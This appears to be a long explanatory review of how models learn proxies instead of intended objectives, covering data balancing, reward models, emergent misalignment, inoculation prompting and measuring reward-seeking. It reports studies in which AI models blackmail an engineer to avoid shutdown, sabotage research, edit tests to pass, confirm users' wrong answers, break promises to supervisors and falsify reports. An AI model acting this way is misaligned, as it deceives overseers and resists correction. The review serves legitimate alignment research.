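| Test | good | Positive |

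Each word appears once with each label in training, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good". Preventing this would require balancing word pairs too, and a vocabulary of 28,000 words has about 392 million pairs.

Balancing pairs can also remove what the model is supposed to learn. In their second example, the label is 1 when two digits differ and 0 when they match (the XOR function).

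| Original input | Label | Added input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | * 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | * 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | * 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | * 1 1 | 1 |

In the original inputs, neither digit predicts the label alone, but the pair determines it. The added inputs balance the pairs, so the two digits alone no longer predict the label. A model could still fit all eight cases by learning that a star reverses the label. Balancing combinations of three would remove that signal too, because identical inputs would then have opposite labels. More generally, if a designer balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, nothing in the data predicts the label.

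Schwartz and Stanovsky do not establish whether any level of balancing can remove every unwanted correlation and still keep enough signal. They also doubt that removing every correlation is desirable. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model should be able to assume so when a text gives no other information. Whether such a correlation is a proxy or part of the intended objective depends on what the designers want.

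Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that partial balancing can still help. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that an earlier method had selected because its labels were ambiguous to a model. This subset had far fewer correlated words than a random sample of the same size, and models trained on such data had generalised better in earlier work. A designer can also balance only the combinations that make up known proxies. Doing so is easier with birds and backgrounds than with text, where the same words can belong to both the proxy and the meaning.

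### What happens to the remaining proxies?

Correcting one proxy may make a model rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures. The label is whether a car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The two proxies are the background and a second object, such as a stop sign or a cow. Each matches the car's type in 95% of training pictures.

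For each label, *GRIT* (2025) reports 3,610 pictures where both proxies, the background and the object, match the label, 190 where only the background doesn't match, 190 where only the object doesn't, and 10 where neither does. Cutting the groups to equal size leaves 800 of the 8,000 pictures when balancing for one proxy and 80 when balancing for both.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, calculated from the gaps that Li and colleagues report. The average weights each group by its share of the training data.

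| Training method | Average | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Discarding to balance background | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Discarding to balance object | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Discarding to balance both | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO with labels for both | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |

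Balancing the object lowered accuracy on pictures with misleading backgrounds from about 82% to 33%. The background still matched the car in 95% of the remaining pictures, so the model could still rely on it. Balancing both proxies prevented this but left too few pictures for the model to learn much about cars. Discarding pictures is therefore a good first choice with one labelled proxy but much less attractive with two. The best method given labels for both proxies scored between 87% and 89% in all three groups with a misleading proxy.

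Methods that infer counterexamples from a model's mistakes had the same problem. In ordinary training, the model learned the background first and the object slightly later. When the first model in Just Train Twice was trained for one pass through the data, the final model relied less on the background and more on the object. The reverse happened when the first model was trained for two passes.

Li and colleagues also found a previously unnoticed proxy in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons contain a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar one to test pictures cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on pictures with altered textures reduced reliance on texture but slightly increased reliance on the watermark.

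### When is it enough to correct some proxies?

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains these trade-offs with a simple linear model. If a feature agrees with the label with probability r, its strength is s = log(r/(1 − r)). With unlimited data and independent features, the model classifies a case correctly when

$$s_{\text{intended}}+\sum_{\text{proxies that agree}}s_j-\sum_{\text{proxies that mislead}}s_j>0.$$

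The sums include only proxies that still predict the label in training. Balancing a proxy perfectly sets its strength to zero.

Suppose the intended feature is right 85% of the time, with a strength of 1.73, and two proxies, the background and an object, are each right 90% of the time, with a strength of 2.20. If only the background misleads, the total is 1.73 − 2.20 + 2.20 = 1.73, and the model is right. After the designers balance the object, it no longer compensates for the misleading background, so the total falls to 1.73 − 2.20 = −0.46 and the model is wrong. When both proxies mislead, balancing the object improves the total from −2.66 to −0.46, but the model is still wrong.

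Alavi proved that in this model, balancing another proxy never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on particular groups. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, since balancing one proxy improved accuracy where both proxies were misleading but lowered it on one of the other groups.

The designers also don't need to balance every proxy. The intended feature only has to be stronger than the remaining proxies combined. If it were right 95% of the time, its strength would be 2.94, and balancing one of the two proxies would be enough. Starting with the strongest proxies keeps the number that need balancing as small as possible. But many weak proxies can add up. Fourteen proxies that are each right 55% of the time have a combined strength of 2.81, and a fifteenth would take them past the intended feature's 2.94.

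Alavi tested the theory by randomly editing training pictures so that chosen proxies no longer predicted the label. Unlike reweighting, this creates counterexamples to several proxies at once. One experiment used 8,000 pictures of cats and dogs with four added proxies, such as a coloured border, that each matched the label 95% of the time. The expected number of training pictures in which all four proxies pointed to the wrong label was only 0.05. Worst-group accuracy was 0% with ordinary training, 34.4% with Group DRO and 70.9% when edits covered all four proxies. The accuracy achievable from the animal alone was about 73%.

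With eight added proxies, editing only four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four pointed to the wrong label. The proxies were also hard to detect one at a time, because changing one rarely changed the network's answer when the other seven still pointed to the same label. In three of five runs, a test based on changed answers found none of the proxies, while a test based on changes in the network's score found all eight.

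Editing can also fail, because mistakes in editing one proxy can make the network rely on another. Alavi edited only the backgrounds in pictures of birds where both the background and a watermark were proxies. When 5% of the edits also replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. In these faulty pictures, the watermark usually still matched the label but the bird did not, so the network learned to rely on the watermark.

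On UrbanCars, exact edits gave a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%, compared with 72.0% for edits by a generative image model. The generated edits rarely damaged the main object, but they often failed to change the proxy.

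## Do curated counterexamples work for language models and reward models?

Curated counterexamples often work, but mainly in contexts that resemble them. The model may keep using the proxy in other contexts, and standard tests can miss this.

Text counterexamples are easy to produce because a language model can write them. But changing only one thing in a sentence is harder than changing the background of a composite photograph.

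### Pairs of answers that differ in one respect

The reward models in this section work like Nait El Barj and Sautory's, but they score a language model's answers instead of runs through a maze. They learn from pairs of answers to the same question, with the better one labeled. If the reward model scores the better answer Δ points higher than the other, the loss is log(1 + e^(−Δ)).

Better answers often are longer, have neater formatting or agree with the user, so a reward model can learn any of these as a proxy for quality. A language model trained with that reward model then learns to write long or sycophantic answers because they score well.

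Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" The better answer in the training data is "The answer to your question is that the capital is Canberra", and the worse one is "Sydney". One reward model gives 3 points for a correct answer, and another gives 3 points for a long one. Both models have the same loss on this pair, whatever its weight, but three new pairs can distinguish them.

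| Pair | Label | Loss when scoring correctness | Loss when scoring length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: long and correct, short and wrong | First is better | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Long answer with "Canberra", same answer with "Sydney" | First is better | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Long answer with "Canberra", just "Canberra" | Tie | 0.69 | 1.55 |
| Original answers, but the question is how bees make honey | Tie | 0.69 | 1.55 |

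For a tie, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible labels:

$$\tfrac12\left[\log(1+e^{-\Delta})+\log(1+e^{\Delta})\right].$$

The loss on a pair labeled as a tie is lowest when both answers have the same score, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. The tie label is right only if the extra words are padding. If they explained something useful, the label would teach the reward model to ignore a real difference in quality.

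In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used such pairs in Crome, a method that changes the training data but not the reward model's design. They started with about 60,000 pairs from a public dataset, UltraFeedback, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash name five qualities that matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy. Gemini then rewrote worse answers to improve one quality and better answers to damage one. The researchers also attached pairs of answers to unrelated questions and labelled the pairs as ties.

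They kept a new pair only if an ordinary reward model's prediction differed from the label by more than 0.2. For example, they discarded a pair labelled as a tie if the model rated it 60 to 40, but kept it if the model rated it 80 to 20. Like other methods that use a model's mistakes to find counterexamples, this filter can keep a pair because its label is wrong. The final dataset was about 3.5 times the size of the original.

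The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. RRM is an earlier method that adds a similar number of pairs, using answers taken from other questions. RewardBench is a standard test, and reWordBench is a version of it with changes that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or added irrelevant text.

| Reward model | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
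|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

The three reward models perform almost equally well on pairs from the same source as the training data, so an ordinary test set would not have shown the difference. Crome's gains on RewardBench came mostly from safety and reasoning questions. In a second type of reward model, Crome scored 65.8% on difficult chat questions, below RRM's 69.2%.

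Some of the gain may come from Gemini's knowledge of what makes an answer good. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the new pairs, accuracy was 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. This was still better than RRM, which suggests that the design of the pairs matters too.

Crome requires identifying the qualities that matter but not the proxies, which helps when there are many possible proxies. But using unrelated questions leaves a gap, because a reward model could learn to ignore length when both answers are off-topic and still reward it when they are on-topic. Such a model would pass the test with the bees but fail the one that compares a padded "Canberra" with a plain one.

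Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between answers with matching content and different styles. In one version, they rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style. This gave the best results on reWordBench, while ties using unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. Both did better than using no ties. They prefer unrelated questions because a rewrite meant to change only style can also change content.

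### Changing the reward model instead

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model rather than the data. Its reward model, CausalRM, splits its internal description of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. A penalty limits how much information the scoring part can carry. A small additional network learns to predict the better answer from the other part, while the main network learns to make that prediction fail. The two parts together must also be enough to reconstruct the original description, which keeps the model from discarding information.

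To test it, they created an artificial proxy by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If the additions were independent, 64% of pairs had the prefix only on the preferred answer (0.8 × 0.8), 32% had it on both or neither, and 4% had it only on the rejected answer, so the training data still contained counterexamples. In the test data, the prefix appeared on 30% of preferred answers and 30% of rejected ones.

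A standard reward model scored 59.2% on the main dialogue tests, 11.4 percentage points lower than the same model trained and tested without the prefix. CausalRM scored 70.6%, a loss of only 1.7 points. The researchers call the prefix sycophantic, but it is only a stock phrase. Real sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, is harder to separate from the content of an answer.

The reason CausalRM ignored the prefix is unclear. The prefix helps predict which answer people preferred, so training with the additional network favors moving it into the scoring part. The limit on information probably helped, since InfoRM, an earlier reward model with such a limit but no split, lost only 4.0 points. The counterexamples in the training data may also have helped.

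CausalRM's scores also varied less with answer length. On maths problems, its average scores across length ranges had a standard deviation of 0.03, while the other reward models clearly favoured shorter answers.

Reward models with similar accuracy can produce language models that perform very differently. On the main maths tests, InfoRM picked the better answer 66.1% of the time, against 67.9% for the standard reward model. The language model trained with InfoRM solved 48.0% of the problems, down from 66.9% before reinforcement learning, while the models trained with the standard reward model and CausalRM solved 67.8% and 74.0% respectively. Yang and colleagues attribute InfoRM's result to reward hacking, because the predicted rewards kept rising as the language model's true accuracy fell.

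### Can a few hundred good examples protect a model?

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to give harmful medical advice may also give malicious answers to questions unrelated to medicine. The training data fit both "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice". Examples of good behaviour on other topics contradict the broader rule.

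Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, tested how well curated counterexamples work when they are scarce. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to give harmful medical advice, and tried to keep it well behaved on everything else using about 300 samples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The bad advice stood in for any skill that is useful in one setting and dangerous in others.

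Mixing these samples into the training data did not protect the model, and slightly reduced its alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight improved its general behaviour, but the model then learned the medical task less well. A better compromise was to add a KL divergence penalty that kept the model's output on the 300 prompts close to what it was before fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of good and bad answers, did about as well.

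One possible reason is that the penalty uses more information from each sample. Ordinary training uses only the word that appears next in the sample answer, while the penalty compares the probabilities of every possible next word. A more diverse set of safety examples also worked better than the original samples, even with simple mixing.

A second experiment used a small Gemma model trained to find greatest common divisors. Some users in the training data proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and their answer was always right. Solving the problem and agreeing with the user therefore led to the same reply. The model became better at maths but also more likely to confirm wrong answers, including to questions about medicine and capital cities.

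The researchers then added counterexamples from a different topic, in which the assistant corrected a user's mistake about a capital city instead of agreeing. The KL penalty again looked promising, and so did a method that removes the part of each training step that would affect the capital-city examples. With only six training runs per method, the results varied too much to rank the methods firmly. On questions about greatest common divisors, only corrections of wrong divisors prevented the sycophancy.

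A toy task showed the same dependence on topic. A model learned to name a colour for each combination of a point and a word. The researchers then retrained it to reverse the colours for words such as "happy", and its accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the retraining data, with its correct colours for 20 points, usually corrected that word and little else. Adding five words from a category such as food also improved accuracy on other categories. Words for negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the reversed ones, were the hardest to correct.

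### Counterexamples or reasons?

Anthropic has used curated examples to correct agentic misalignment in its Claude models. Agentic misalignment occurs when a model acting on its own with software tools does something harmful to reach its goal. In one fictional test scenario, models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem in Claude 4 mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools.

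The researchers first tried the obvious counterexamples. They had Claude generate situations much like the tests, where an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Training on these had surprisingly little effect. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are words or parts of words.

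| Added training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | | 19% |

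The researchers added instructions about values when generating answers, to get more ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, which suggests that the reasons mattered more than the actions. The result held when they cut all the datasets to 8,000 transcripts.

The advice dataset resembles the tests less. In it, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight asks the assistant what to do. The assistant has no goal of its own at stake and takes no action. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to follow the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Kutasov and colleagues say that these conversations reduced agentic misalignment to zero, although the comparison without the rewriting step implies about 1%.

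These conversations are counterexamples to "do whatever achieves the goal", at least when giving advice. But the questions were the same with and without the final rewriting, and the rate was 1% in one case and 19% in the other. Relevant dilemmas were therefore not enough, and the quality of the answers accounted for most of the difference.

Counterexamples and reasons may differ less than they seem to. When an assistant carries on with its task instead of resorting to blackmail, its behaviour could have several causes. For example, it may be refusing to act unethically, or it may not have noticed the opportunity. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong rules out the second. Since the model trains on every word of an answer, reasons can work as more detailed counterexamples. This would not fully explain why training on advice to users carries over so well to the model's own actions, and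 the researchers say they lack a complete explanation for several of their results.

Training on situations like the tests also makes the tests less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on situations like the tests. The experimental model trained on the advice dataset also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

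In another change, which was closer to balancing, the researchers added tool descriptions to chats with harmful requests, even though the requests never needed tools. Tools had rarely appeared in the earlier safety training data, so a model could learn to be careful only when no tools were present. With the new chats, behaviour in the tests improved slightly faster during reinforcement learning.

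### Leaving the flawed data in place

Inoculation prompting needs no counterexamples. It adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on programming data in which some solutions cheated by handling only the cases in the tests. Every training prompt included a request for such cheating. The trained model still learned to program, but without the instruction it cheated much less than a model trained on the original prompts.

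Suppose a model would write a particular cheating solution with probability 0.01 by default and 0.8 when asked to cheat. The loss on that solution is −log 0.01, or about 4.6, without the instruction and 0.22 with it. With the instruction, the model can fit the data almost without changing, so training does little to change its default behaviour. Consistent with this, instructions usually worked better when they made the original model misbehave more.

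Inoculation experiments also used maths problems where the user's guess was always right, as in the experiment with greatest common divisors. Inoculation keeps the correlation between solving the problem and agreeing with the user, but makes sycophancy depend on an instruction that is later removed.

To use inoculation, designers have to know which behaviour they want to prevent, as they do when writing counterexamples by hand. Wichers and colleagues found that it sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful requests, and that its effect sometimes weakened with longer training. They tested it only in supervised fine-tuning.

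Part of the measured benefit comes from conditional learning. If a fixed sentence appears in every training prompt, the model may learn to behave as trained only when it sees that sentence. The effects of training then look weaker in tests without the sentence, regardless of its content. In several experiments, irrelevant sentences also suppressed what the model had learned, and inoculation prompts often suppressed wanted behaviour along with unwanted behaviour. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt usually restored some of the wanted behaviour, but often some of the unwanted behaviour as well. The contribution of conditional learning varies greatly between experiments.

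Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that the unwanted behaviour can easily return. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that normally makes it identify as Hitler in response to an unusual formatting instruction, but added the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without this prompt, most of the trained models almost never said that they were Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation did so in 31% of answers. When the prompt was included in testing, the rate was close to 100%. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the behaviour.

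In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so in the prompt (an inoculation prompt). When it was tested with the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers. Using training answers written by GPT-4.1 itself reduced this to 11.6%.

### Good behaviour that depends on the context

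Counterexamples carry the same risk, because if all the examples of good behaviour look alike, the model may behave well only on prompts that resemble them.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this by mixing insecure computer code with harmless conversations in varying proportions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions when insecure code made up anywhere from 0% to 90% of the training data. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The rate rose to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%, so increasing the harmless share from 10% to 80% lowered the rate by only 2.7 percentage points.

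The harmless conversations did not contradict the link between code and bad behaviour, because none of them involved code. A set of recipes had the same fault. Every fish recipe contained poison and all the others were safe, so the set had no safe fish recipe to serve as a counterexample. A model trained on a mixture with 20% fish recipes answered ordinary questions safely, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip.

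Training on harmless conversations afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, a model first trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding instruction, which was still about ten times its rate without that instruction.

Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, added the missing counterexamples automatically. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice, plus 1,080 ordinary questions with good answers. Half of these ordinary questions were copies of the other half, with a sentence from the bad-advice data attached and the good answer unchanged. For example, one copy begins with a user feeling overwhelmed by security alerts, then asks for the Instagram account of a character from *Frozen*.

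The sentence describes a situation but contains no request, so the situation alone no longer indicates whether to give bad advice. The program copies these sentences from the training prompts with a simple text rule, so nobody has to name the topic or find the harmful examples.

For the test, the researchers put a sentence about security, law or medicine before a general question, such as how to make money quickly. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

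| Examples added to the bad advice | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| 1,080 ordinary examples | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| 540 ordinary examples, each used twice | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| 540 examples and copies with everyday situations | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| 540 examples and copies with situations from the bad-advice data | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

Using the same examples twice, which is equivalent to doubling their weight, made no clear difference, but the new combinations of situation and good answer did. Even everyday situations helped a lot, apparently because the model had partly learned to give bad advice whenever a request followed a description of a situation.

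The counterexamples made up about 8% of the training data. In preliminary runs on security advice, Mai and Kaczér used a different set of situations, written by a language model, and put them in 25%, 50% or 75% of the added examples. The rates of misaligned answers were 2.3%, 1.5% and 1.3%. If the total number of examples was the same as in the main runs, these shares were about 4%, 8% and 12% of all training data. Once the right kind of counterexample was present, adding more helped only a little.

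The method did not affect the narrow task. The models still gave bad advice more than 92% of the time when asked directly about the trained topic. Most of the remaining misaligned answers to general questions were also bad advice about a situation the user had mentioned. For example, a user might mention a health problem in passing, and the model would respond to that instead of answering the question.

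These results come from one small model, tested on situations from the same topics as the counterexamples. The method also can't protect against a context that never appears in the fine-tuning prompts. For example, if bad behaviour depends on the format of the answer, copying descriptions of users' situations will not help.

### Finding the contexts that matter

Developers of large models usually don't know which contexts matter. They assemble training data from many separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour and each with its own style and topics. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how models learn accidental associations between these behaviours and the style or topics of the collections. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. It evidently could do the sum, but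 something about the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

Their program, SURF, looks for such failures and does not require the proxy to be specified in advance. It combines features of prompts, such as topic, language and format, and has a language model write questions with those features. Another model scores how inappropriate the answers are. SURF then uses the features from the worst failures more often in the next round. This resembles the adversary that selected game levels by regret, except that SURF relies on a language model's scores instead of a known reward.

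They also traced failures to the published training data of Tülu 3, an open model. Many failures had simple causes, such as an unnoticed correlation within one collection. Later reinforcement learning did not reliably remove these associations. Once developers know which collection is responsible, they can add examples with the same style or topic but a different behaviour.

A more general approach is to vary the training data before anyone finds a failure. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes adding a small share of cases about much larger decisions, such as whether a model should escape its developers' control, and varying their irrelevant details. It reports no experiments. It also warns that such cases could backfire if they conflict with the rest of training. If most of a model's training rewarded seeking power, and a few examples had it conclude that it would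 never seek power, the model might abandon that conclusion when it later reasoned about its goals.

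## What if the proxy is the grader's approval?

Reweighting can't correct this proxy unless some of the labels come from a better source than the usual grader. A grader is whatever scores a model's outputs in training, such as a person, a set of software tests or a reward model. Unlike most proxies, such as the background of a bird photograph, the grader's approval can't disagree with the label, because the grader supplies the label. A model that predicts what the grader will reward and produces it fits every training case, including the ones the grader gets wrong.

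Suppose a model writes programs, and automatic tests determine its reward. The intended objective is to write a program that does what the user wants, and the proxy is to write one that passes the tests. What the model learns from a task depends on whether the tests are correct and whether the model can tell if they are.

| | The model can tell | The model can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The grader is right | Both goals lead to the same program and the same reward | Usually the same, unless the model wrongly expects a mistake |
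| The grader is wrong | Seeking approval earns more reward, so training favours the proxy | Both goals lead to the same program, which loses reward |

When the grader is right, pursuing the intended objective and pursuing the grader's approval usually produce the same loss, so reweighting those examples doesn't favor either goal. A model that seeks approval loses reward if it wrongly expects the grader to make a mistake. But it can avoid further losses by learning to predict the grader better, without changing its goal.

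Suppose that 20 of 1,000 tasks have a faulty test, which rejects the correct program and accepts one adapted to the fault. A model that always writes correct programs earns the reward on 98% of the tasks, while a model that writes whatever passes earns it on all of them. Giving the 20 faulty tasks a weight of 25 lowers the first model's score to 66% and leaves the second's at 100%. The same weight exposed the background classifier in the bird example, but here it strengthens the proxy because the labels are wrong. If an expert corrects the 20 labels, the first model's weighted score rises to 100% and the second's falls to 66%.

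Rewarding the wrong behaviour can also affect what a model does in other situations. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models that earned reward for misbehaving took harmful actions 6 to 11 percentage points more often when tested as agents than models given similar training on benign prompts. The rate of egregious misalignment stayed at or below 0.5%.

The earlier remedies assumed correct rewards on the counterexamples. When the proxy is the grader's approval, getting correct rewards is most of the problem. Even correct rewards may not be enough, because the expert's labels count against "do what the tests reward" but also fit "do what the expert would approve".

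### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

This argument goes back to work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show under each plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. The footage can also look good when a plan replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera.

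The researchers therefore want to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" It can use everything the AI worked out when predicting the footage. They contrast two reporters that training might produce. The "direct translator" puts the AI's own understanding of the situation into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage.

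If people label only scenes they fully understand, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If people make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and gets a lower loss than the direct translator. Once the AI finds a plan that fools everyone, the direct translator reports that the diamond was stolen, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

One way to get better labels is to have a person plan the tampering and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the planner exploits number 9. An observer who considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 gets it right, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands, such as an unknown effect in transistors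 that corrupts the camera's memory.

AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than any process people can follow, so bringing people up to the AI's level could take far more resources than training the AI did. Each improvement in the labels rules out one human simulator, but a simulator of the better-informed person still fits the improved labels.

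They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their argument does not show how often better labels would fail in practice. They also thought it plausible that a network would learn to translate directly, since it has already inferred what is happening. As with other ties, the outcome depends on inductive bias.

Later research reads the answer from a model's internal activations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear classifiers applied to the middle layers could usually recover the correct answer, regardless of the model's output. A model can evidently represent the right answer internally while its output follows another rule. But an error tied to one name is much simpler than a general habit of predicting what a grader will believe.

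### Measuring reliance on the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether real models rely on this proxy. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Earning high reward is not enough, because a model can do that without any concept of reward, as the CoinRun agent did by running right.

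In one of their tests, a user asked for an odd number, while stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in training answered 4. But capable models may recognise such a prompt as a test and follow the user's request because they expect evaluators to prefer that. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training rather than through the prompt.

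They made two copies of a model. One copy trained on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred the opposite. The other copy trained on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described what the grader and users wanted but never how AI models behaved, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then wrote programs for the same tasks. If f is one of the two styles, the measure of reward-seeking is

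$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

Here R is the share of programs written in style f, G is the grader and D is the other party. The first term is for the copy that believes the grader prefers f and the other party doesn't, and the second is for the copy with the opposite beliefs.

Changing only one party's preference did not work. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style. It adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law. Giving the two parties opposite preferences forces the model to choose between them.

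The styles were morally insignificant choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The alternatives to the grader were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law.

The researchers checked the measure on a model that already cheated for reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks where it was rewarded only for passing the tests, and it had learned to edit them. On short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour for one style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. Similar training raised the gap in another open model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points, which agreed with Redwood's impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the measure evidently detected something broader than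 test editing.

A second check gave less clear results. The researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, but less than the original model had, so the training had moved it in the right direction.

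### How reliance grew during training

Højmark and colleagues then examined four saved checkpoints of o3 from a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew against all three rivals during the run. The gaps between the rivals changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more obedient to whoever the documents described. The growth was clear on short tasks but mixed on some of the others.

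Another test measured honesty. The model could get the access it needed only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

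| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Reading that the leadership demanded honesty barely changed that rate, but reading that the grader rewarded honesty reduced it to nearly zero. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both made honesty more salient. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

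The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents' claims more often in its reasoning, which could explain part of the growth. When the researchers counted only answers that recalled the preferences correctly, the gap in programming style still grew. But this left very few of the early checkpoint's answers, at most 1.1% on each of ten sets of tasks. All the evidence of growth comes from a single training run. The results on cheating models support the link with reinforcement learning, though that training rewarded cheating unusually directly.

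The method measures reliance on the proxy but doesn't remove it. It trains copies of the model only for comparison and leaves the original unchanged. Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement during training as an early warning, since a sudden rise could mean that the grader is rewarding something the developers don't want. The developers would still have to find and replace the faulty labels.

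### Where could better labels come from?

Experts could check a subset of the training data. Suppose the tests are wrong on 2% of 100,000 programming tasks, and the model can spot every fault. If experts check 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, they will correct about 20 labels. The remaining tasks still contain about 1,980 wrong labels that reward the proxy, so each corrected task needs a weight of 99 just to cancel them. With so much weight on 20 tasks, the effective sample size would be small. Training only on the checked tasks avoids the wrong labels but discards 99% of the data. If the experts instead choose tasks that look different from the rest, the model may learn to satisfy the experts on those tasks and the tests everywhere else.

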